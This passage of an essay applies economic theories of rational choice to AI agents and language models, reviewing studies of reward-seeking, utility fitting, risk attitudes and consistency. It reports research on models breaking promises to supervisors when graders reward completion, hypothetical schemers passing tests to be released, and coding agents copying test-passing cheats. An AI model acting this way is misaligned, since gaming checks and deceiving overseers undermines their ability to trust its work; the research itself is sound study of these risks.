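where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. This is a looser version of transitivity that allows for random error. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

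Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had seen only one goal object at a time. The result supports modelling trained agents as maximizers, at least for small networks in mazes. But a forecaster needs to know an agent's training history as well as its latest reward, because preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An economist may similarly need to know how a firm acquired its habits.

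### Does a network pursue its reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward only makes a network more likely to repeat the kind of computation that led to the reward. In Turner's view, people misunderstand this when they expect a very capable network to want reward, in the sense that it would give up completing the task to get it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever led the robot to recognize the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it won't necessarily try to press the button, because training has never reinforced decisions made in order to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing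 and leave more rubbish on the floor.

Turner considered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He answered that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He added that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. Friedman could have accepted much of this, since he thought a firm might survive by habit without seeking profit. But he wanted to predict behaviour in markets, where survival continues to depend on profit. Turner's robot will act differently from a reward maximizer as soon as it can get reward without clearing any rubbish.

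In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour agents that choose this way over time, unless reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Suppose 2% of the tests for a programming task are wrong. A network that tries to write correct code can pass 98% of them, while one that tries to pass the tests can pass them all. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward need not decide which network training produces, because other features of the training procedure may favour the one that tries to write correct code.

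Training on a wide variety of tasks might strengthen Christiano's case. The habit of working out what earns reward can grow stronger in every task, whereas a habit that suits one task grows stronger only when that task comes up. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough. Turner allowed that broad training might reinforce thinking about reward. He limited his argument to a common family of training methods and had not yet analysed networks that start as language models.

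*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of network that could all earn the highest possible reward:

- **A reward-seeker** pursues reward, or something closely tied to it.
- **A schemer** has a long-term aim and behaves well in training so that it can pursue this aim after its release.
- **A patchwork** has many narrow motives, each of which matters only in certain situations.

A schemer or a reward-seeker may resemble the ideal agent, but a patchwork need not. According to the essay, diverse training will probably work against very fragmented patchworks, because they lack a suitable motive for new tasks. The essay also points out that selection acts only on the situations that arise in training, testing and use. Selection may therefore favour consistent behaviour in those situations without making the system consistent everywhere.

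The best evidence on the dispute comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from different points in a reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automatic process that scores answers) that rewards completing tasks and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed it to finish the job.

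| Version of the model | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On tests of coding style, the model also increasingly sided with the grader, while its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion article by Højmark and colleagues, reports that a late version of the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

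This supports Christiano's view that more training can make a network pursue reward itself, and the odd-number case fits Turner's own definition of such a network. But the trend varied across tests, and all the versions came from a run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the situation. A model's reasoning might refer to graders when it is programming and to the user when it is chatting. To forecast such a model's behaviour, an economist would need to know what it predicts a grader will reward, which may differ from what its developers want.

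### Who exploits an AI system's mistakes?

If a firm repeatedly overpays, its suppliers profit from the mistake and its rivals can undercut it. A released AI system faces similar pressure only if someone gains from its mistakes. A coding assistant might prefer software library A to B, B to C, and C to A, but nobody trades libraries with it for money, so nobody has a reason to use these circular preferences as a money pump.

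An AI system that shops, bargains or trades faces people who can profit from its errors, but they may not drive the errors out. Suppose a booking assistant pays $3 too much whenever a hotel's description contains the word "flexible". Hotels will soon learn to include the word. Over a million bookings, they gain $3 million, but each customer loses only $3 and may never notice. A company that made this mistake with its own money would lose the $3 million itself. The assistant has no money to lose, so it will keep overpaying until its users leave or its developer retrains it, and the hotels benefit from keeping the flaw secret.

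Exploitation therefore pushes an AI system towards consistency only if the losses reach someone who can identify their cause and change or replace the system. Developers can also look for flaws before release, but they will find only those their tests can reveal.

### Competition over which systems survive

Developers and users provide a second kind of selection by deciding which systems to keep. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect market forces to shape which AI agents companies build and sell. These forces could favour systems that serve their users well, but an agent's value to one buyer may depend on which agents other buyers have. One type might work best with copies of itself, while another might succeed by exploiting a rival type.

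Bargaining shows why users may choose agents that do not maximize their users' money in every negotiation. Suppose two people send agents to divide $100. A tough agent that refuses anything below $60 will get $60 from an opponent willing to accept $40, but if both people choose tough agents, there is no deal and both get nothing. An agent that maximized its user's money would accept $50 rather than nothing, but users might avoid it because tough opponents could take advantage of it. Hadfield and Koh worry that such choices could lead to a race to the bottom. Schaffer's spiteful firm similarly improved its chances of survival by giving up profit.

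Buyers may also be unable to tell good systems from bad ones. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods or more AI. Some machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. The faster copiers spread until AI produces only more AI and people have nothing left to consume. Selection in this economy is strong, but it favours the machines that multiply fastest over the most useful ones.

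*The behavioral selection model* raises a related concern about how developers select models. If a developer tests for reward-seeking by offering a model a high reward for harmful behaviour, a simple reward-seeker will accept and be detected, but a schemer trying to get released will refuse if it recognizes the test. Discarding every model that fails could therefore leave the developer with either a well-behaved model or one that is good at passing tests.

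Hadfield and Koh mostly raise questions and describe theoretical models, since there is little evidence yet on how markets select AI agents. There is more evidence on pricing software. In experiments, independent learning algorithms have kept prices above the competitive level, and research on German petrol stations after 2017 suggests the same. One explanation is that the algorithms explore too little to learn what would happen if they acted differently. If so, companies may keep using software that is profitable even though it has not found its best strategy.

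### Errors that copies share

Becker's random shoppers bought like a maximizer on average because their deviations were independent. Hadfield and Koh apply the same condition to AI systems that shop for people. The systems' mistakes need not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. But when many buyers use copies of one agent, the copies may all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh mention automated trading, which probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion in market value disappeared within 15 minutes.

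Suppose each agent's estimate of a product's value has an error with a standard deviation of $10. If 10,000 copies of one model all make the same error, their average is typically off by $10, just like a single estimate. If the 10,000 are divided equally among five models whose errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by $10/√5, or about $4.50, and adding more copies of each model wouldn't reduce that.

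Real copies of a language model are not perfectly correlated, because they receive different instructions and usually choose their words partly at random. Averaging can remove these differences but not a bias that all the copies share. Models from different companies may also share biases if they learned from similar text.

Copies can also become more alike by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told them not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report a task that could not be done as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that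 recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. A forecaster who had tested agents one at a time might expect about 70 of 1,000 agents to cheat, give or take 8. If all 1,000 first saw an accepted cheat, the number could be closer to 940.

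To find out why agents copied a cheat, Vaid showed them the same one with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, but even without it, many copied a method that worked.

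Cheating spread even without acceptance labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, the final share was 12%.

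The effect on later tasks was less consistent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

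These results show that the agents' departures from their instructions were not independent, so a larger group would not have averaged them away. The results are still consistent with rational agents, since an agent that cared only about passing the tests would have good reason to copy a cheat. A mixture of models might do better. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model is safest may depend on the task.

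Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents influence each other or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

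## Whether language models choose as if they maximized utility

Training does not guarantee that a language model has consistent preferences, so researchers have offered models thousands of choices and checked whether a utility function fits the answers. The check is informative only if some possible answers would fail it.

### What a test can rule out

Suppose an assistant orders tea instead of coffee on Monday and coffee instead of tea on Tuesday. No utility function that ranks one drink above the other fits both orders, but a function over "tea on Monday", "coffee on Tuesday" and so on does. If outcomes are described this finely, some utility function fits any behaviour. A function that gives every option the same utility also fits any behaviour, since an indifferent agent may choose anything. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same, and exclude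 the agent that is indifferent to everything.

Economists who study purchases treat a basket of goods as the same outcome on every shopping trip. They also assume that for any basket there is a slightly different one that the agent would strictly prefer. Let $x_t$ be the basket that the agent buys at prices $p_t$. It is directly revealed preferred to another basket $x_s$ if the agent could have afforded $x_s$ at the time:

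$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

A chain of such comparisons also counts, so if $x_1$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_2$, and $x_2$ to $x_3$, then $x_1$ is revealed preferred to $x_3$. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, then $x_t$ was not cheaper than $x_s$ when the agent bought $x_s$:

$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

Otherwise the agent passed over a basket that it likes at least as much, and that would have left it money for something better still. Here is an agent that breaks the rule:

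| Prices of the two goods | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 units | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 units | 10 | 8 |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other basket, which was cheaper, and had 2 left over. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other.

This axiom is so useful because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, which Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*. A finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if they maximize some utility function of the permitted kind. If any such function fits, so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave. Purchases that satisfy the axiom will therefore pass any other test of utility maximization on the same data, although many different functions may fit them.

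Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which measures how badly purchases violate the axiom. To calculate it, an economist counts a basket as turned down only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent, and then finds the largest $e$ that removes every contradiction. In the example, the other basket always cost 80% of the agent's spending, so the index is 0.8. Purchases that satisfy the axiom score 1. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) explains the score in terms of a saving that the agent missed. The agent wasted 2 of its 10 on the first trip if it likes the basket of 4 and 2 at least as much as the basket of 2 and 4, and on the second trip if it doesn't.

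A good score means little if the test is easy. Suppose a shopper picks a random point on each of these two budget lines. On each line, she could also have afforded a third of the points at the other line's prices, with money to spare. She contradicts herself only if both her picks fall in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes eight times out of nine. More budgets give her more chances to fail, but the choice of budgets still matters. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that an agent with unstable preferences can score differently on different sets of budgets, and that the index can become more lenient as preferences become less stable.

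*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies the test's axiom to worms and notes that an agent can satisfy it with or without using reasoning to choose.

### Splitting a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to divide between two goods. The decisions concerned risk, payments at different times, sharing with another person, and food. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas. Human subjects scored lower, and simulated shoppers choosing at random scored lower still. GPT-3.5 also responded more strongly than people to changes in price, though even Becker's random shoppers buy less when prices rise.

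The result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5. Andrews also points out that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A harder test can make people look much less rational. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) describes an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied the axiom, and the average index was 0.870. They had far more opportunities to contradict themselves than the people in the GPT-3.5 study, so they may have been no less consistent.

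Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its purchases substantially less consistent. He recommends testing a model within one role at a time, since it is not obvious that a model should have the same preferences in every role. On this view, the claim that a model chooses as if it maximized utility applies only within a role, and an economist must know the role to forecast the model's purchases.

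### Ranking hundreds of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied choices that do not involve prices. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", by replying A or B. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

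They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick $x$ 76% of the time. The researchers searched for the means and standard deviations that best matched the answers, and used them to predict comparisons outside the fit. The predictions became steadily more accurate as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the paper uses to measure scale.

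Loops also became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a loop in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are loops. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. These models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of complete preferences, but this evidence is weaker because the format requires an answer even from a model with no preference.

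To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a fitted utility of 0, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is 0.6 instead, the error is 0.1. The average error was smaller in larger models. This also held for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028.

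This test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. In their method, the gaps between utilities come from choices among lotteries, whereas here they come from how often the model changes its answer. An agent could obey all four axioms and still show errors if how often it changed its answer did not track the size of those gaps. The falling error is good evidence that larger models come closer to maximizing expected utility, but the remaining error does not prove that they violate the axioms.

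Mazeika and colleagues also estimated the utilities from the models' internal activity, and in larger models these estimates were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This doesn't show that the models perform a calculation like Bernoulli's, because a network can carry information that tracks its choices without using that information to make them. A utility function can also fit a model's choices well when the model's preferences are bad. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

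### One noisy ordering or several

Loops can come from random error or from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose the three members of a committee rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority votes form a loop even though each member's ranking is consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a language model resembles such a committee. They asked seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, to compare every pair in each of four lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels to rule these out as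 causes of loops.

Under their test, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, if it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

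Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can account for the answers. Their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it assumes that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 6, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula predicts that the model picks A over B 57% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C 63% of the time. These answers would fail the test even though they come from a single ordering. A clear loop like the one with the athlete is harder to explain, since even this formula never predicts that the majority choices form a loop.

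The researchers next fitted a model with up to five orderings, each weighted by how often it decides the answer. They summarized the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model (size in billions of adjustable numbers) | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
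| DeepSeek-R1 (14) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35) | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

† The estimation did not converge well.

The highest estimates of the number of orderings are rough, because the fit could not find more than five and became unreliable in trials with artificial data that contained five. Still, the mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did, whereas a mixture with too many parameters would tend to predict them worse. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the sacrifice dilemmas.

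Some of the extra orderings reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two orderings that together accounted for 41% of its answers, and 41st in the ordering that accounted for the most. Denver is the 19th largest American city, so a forecaster who read the loops as a conflict of goals would be mistaken. A conflict of values is more plausible in the sacrifice dilemmas. People's answers there also came from several orderings, including one that mostly favored sparing children and pregnant women and another that mostly favored sparing doctors and executives. In eight of the 28 cases in the table, however, the fit settled on a single ordering, so a mixture cannot explain any inconsistencies that remain in those cases.

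### Whether the dollar values add up

A model may rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. This matters for software that asks a language model what a customer would pay and then shops for them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models for this use, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of a user's tastes and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotels.

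Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $500 for flight A, which costs $400, and at most $380 for flight B, which costs $300. By these estimates, A leaves the user $100 better off and B leaves the user $80 better off. If the researchers then ask how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the consistent answer is a $20 cut. If the model's answer is instead a $30 increase, no set of dollar values fits all three answers. Booking software would choose A if it relied on the first two answers and B if it relied on the third.

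The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They looked for the dollar values that best fitted the averages, placing no restriction on how a flight's features affect its value. For all six models, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of values per user fitted all the averages. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two ways of comparing a pair of offers gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

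The inconsistency may often be negligible for a travel site that only needs to choose between two flights, but it probably matters for one that sets hotel prices from the answers. Ford and colleagues studied the models' judgments about a described user, which need not match any preferences the models themselves have. They also assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to the user whatever else the user pays. They did not ask people the same questions, and people may be just as inconsistent.

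### Choices under risk

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, come closer to the ideal agent than conversational models, which reply directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that the models complied with the axioms more often when they could reason before answering.

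Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar split among 20 models choosing between pairs of gambles. They compared the models with an agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 correlated with this agent's at 0.86 or more, while those of the leading conversational models correlated at less than 0.5. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the split, since versions of the same open model with and without it fell on opposite sides of it.

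A low correlation with this agent does not by itself show irrationality, since an agent that maximizes expected utility may give up some average payoff for safety, as Bernoulli's merchant did. Stronger evidence against the conversational models is that they often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described the same payoffs as losses instead of gains. No utility function over payoffs produces those changes. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers presented in many ways.

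Ge and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory. It reproduced GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 1.00) and GPT-4.1's much less well (0.55). Maximizing the average payoff is a special case of prospect theory, so the theory can fit an agent with no biases, and its close fit to GPT-5.1 does not mean that the model shares human biases. The parameters are also hard to interpret. For the human participants, one version of the theory gave a risk parameter of 0.87, close to the value of 1 for someone who is neutral about risk. Another version fitted about equally well but gave 0.04, which implies extreme caution.

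Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted prospect theory to nine models that chose between sure amounts and coin tosses. The theory fitted eight of them better than the alternatives did. Yet the weight on losses was between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. For an agent with a weight of 1.28 and no other distortion, a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 1.28 × 100 = 11, so it would accept a bet that Tversky and Kahneman's median student would decline. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Prospect theory fitted better mainly because it also captured smaller departures from maximizing the average payoff, such as a tendency to take the sure amount when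 the averages were equal.

Even a reasoning model's attitude to risk can depend on the prompt. Tak and colleagues studied one small model, Qwen-3-4B. It normally gambled when the average payoff favoured gambling, but when a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility.

### Position and irrelevant options

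In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, answering immediately with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. All twelve models passed a test of whether they favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Eleven ranked three portfolios consistently in at least 96% of the relevant cases, while Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%.

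The researchers summarized each model's attitude to risk in a utility function:

$$V = m - \beta\,(s^2 + m^2)$$

where $m$ is the expected return in percent, $s$ is the standard deviation, and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. The estimates of $\beta$ ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen, they are worth 4.6 and 6.9, so it should take the riskier one. For Ministral they are worth 1.0 and −1.4, so it should take the safer one. A customer's savings may therefore depend on which company's model the bank uses.

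The models did much worse when a change should have made no difference. Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios labelled A and B, which an unbiased model would choose equally often. GPT-4o put over 99% of its probability on one of them. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice when one is only slightly better. Suppose a model slightly prefers portfolio X to Y and would choose it 73% of the time if position had no effect. With a strong bias towards whichever portfolio comes first, it might choose X 98% of the time when X comes first, but only 12% of the time when Y does.

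Buchanan and Foster removed this bias before testing for loops by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between every pair of outcomes. Averaging helps reveal a weak preference hidden by the bias. But a user asks the question once, in one order, and a forecaster who ignores the order will often predict the wrong answer.

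Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others also changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other, though an ideal agent would ignore the addition. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means no change, the twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. GPT-4o scored about 0.3. A score of 0.3 means the odds changed by a factor of 5.7, enough to turn a 50% chance into 85%. A shift of that size can leave a strong preference in place, so the problem mostly affects close choices.

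The researchers also trained preferences into a small Llama model, using two chosen values of $\beta$ as targets, and its choices then matched the targets closely. A bank that wants a particular attitude to risk may be able to train a model to have it instead of hoping that a model already does.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models tested | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Purchases that contradict each other |
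| Mazeika and colleagues | 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o | Loops, or choices that one noisy ordering predicts badly |
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion adjustable numbers | Choice frequencies that one ordering with equal noise cannot produce |
| Ford and colleagues | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Average dollar answers that do not add up |
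| Ge and colleagues | 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Taking a lower average payoff, or changing with order or wording |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Loops, or sensitivity to position and to worse options |

Part of the disagreement comes from the options the models choose between. If a model's choices follow the formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents, three outcomes with equal scores produce loops 25% of the time. If each score is 1 point above the next, the rate falls to 13%, and if the gaps are 3 points, it falls to 0.4%. A list that ranges from pet parrots to the legal rights of AIs probably contains many wide gaps in score, while a list of jokes may contain mostly near-ties. The same model could therefore look almost perfectly consistent on the first list and much less consistent on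 the second.

The utility function fitted to a model's answers can also vary greatly with how the questions are asked. Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, it often gave extreme ratings even to small amounts. When two of the models rated all the sums together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money.

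Whether larger models are more rational also depends on the task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put classic psychological questions to models from 2023 and 2024. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the larger and newer models were usually more rational. On questions about preferences, they made more of the choices that most people make but expected utility theory rules out. Claude 3 Opus made such choices on four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 on one. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences. These models came before the reasoning models that did best in the gambling experiments, so the trend may since have reversed.

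Finally, the tests differ in strictness. With enough answers, a researcher can reject any exact claim, including the claim that a language model has one utility function, even if the departures are tiny. An efficiency index of 0.997 and a rejection at high statistical significance could describe the same behaviour. An economist who wants to use the ideal-agent model needs to know how large the errors are for the particular choices and the language model making them. Many of the language models in these studies are small, and their developers have replaced many of the others. The study with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 asked them what a described user would pay, so it doesn't show how consistently they choose when the preferences are their own.

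## Whether a fitted utility function predicts behaviour outside the test

A company might fit a utility function to thousands of a language model's choices, find that it predicts held-out choices well, and then use it to forecast how the model will negotiate or how carefully it will write a report. The held-out choices only test the function on more questions of the same kind. Economists have long argued about how much a theory's past success supports using it for something new.

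### Why a test drive is not enough

Hausman compared economic theories to used cars. Even if a buyer cares only about whether a car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, a test drive is only a small sample of what the car will do. A mechanic who looks under the hood and finds a cracked hose has learned something about future journeys. This inspection is most useful when the buyer plans to drive in new conditions, or when the car has broken down. Hausman was objecting to Friedman's reasoning, which implies that the buyer should take the test drive and ignore whatever the mechanic finds.

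Hausman accepted that some faults don't matter for the purpose at hand, such as a broken air conditioner in a car used in Alaska. He also agreed that a buyer has less need of a mechanic if a car has run without trouble for seven years.

Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, makes the same argument about a computer program that does calculations. If someone could check every possible calculation, there would be no point in studying the program's algorithm. Since nobody can, studying the algorithm may give further reason to trust the program or show which mistakes it will make. For example, a program might add small numbers correctly a million times but store its results in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. A programmer who reads the code can tell, before anyone tries it, that the program will fail on 20,000 + 20,000.

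### Relations that break when governments use them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect some fitted relations to fail just when governments start to rely on them. People adapt to a new policy, and their adaptation changes the relation. Friedman had expected this of the Phillips curve, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that, in percent,

$$\text{unemployment} = 6 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

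In a hypothetical economy, unemployment equals 6% minus half of the difference between actual and expected inflation. For decades, inflation varies randomly around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations finds that unemployment equals 7% minus half of inflation, which fits every year perfectly. The government relies on this formula and raises inflation to 6%, hoping to bring unemployment down to 4%. This works until people expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 6 − 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 6%, but inflation remains higher.

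Hausman uses the Phillips curve to distinguish instruments for predicting, such as a barometer, from instruments for acting on things, such as a hammer. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. People can predict from a stable correlation, but to control an outcome they have to know what causes it.

Many economists responded to Lucas by building their models from preferences and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. They hoped that the utility function would carry over to new circumstances. Whether a language model's fitted utility function does too is an empirical question.

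Friedman could reply that a theory's range of application is part of the hypothesis, as in his example of basing-point pricing. On this view, a utility function fitted to A-or-B questions doesn't cover essays, so failing to predict them would not count against it. This is a fair defence of the function, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether to trust the function in a new setting. The forecaster can test it there, as Friedman would recommend, or learn enough about how the model makes its choices to judge which settings are alike.

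### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

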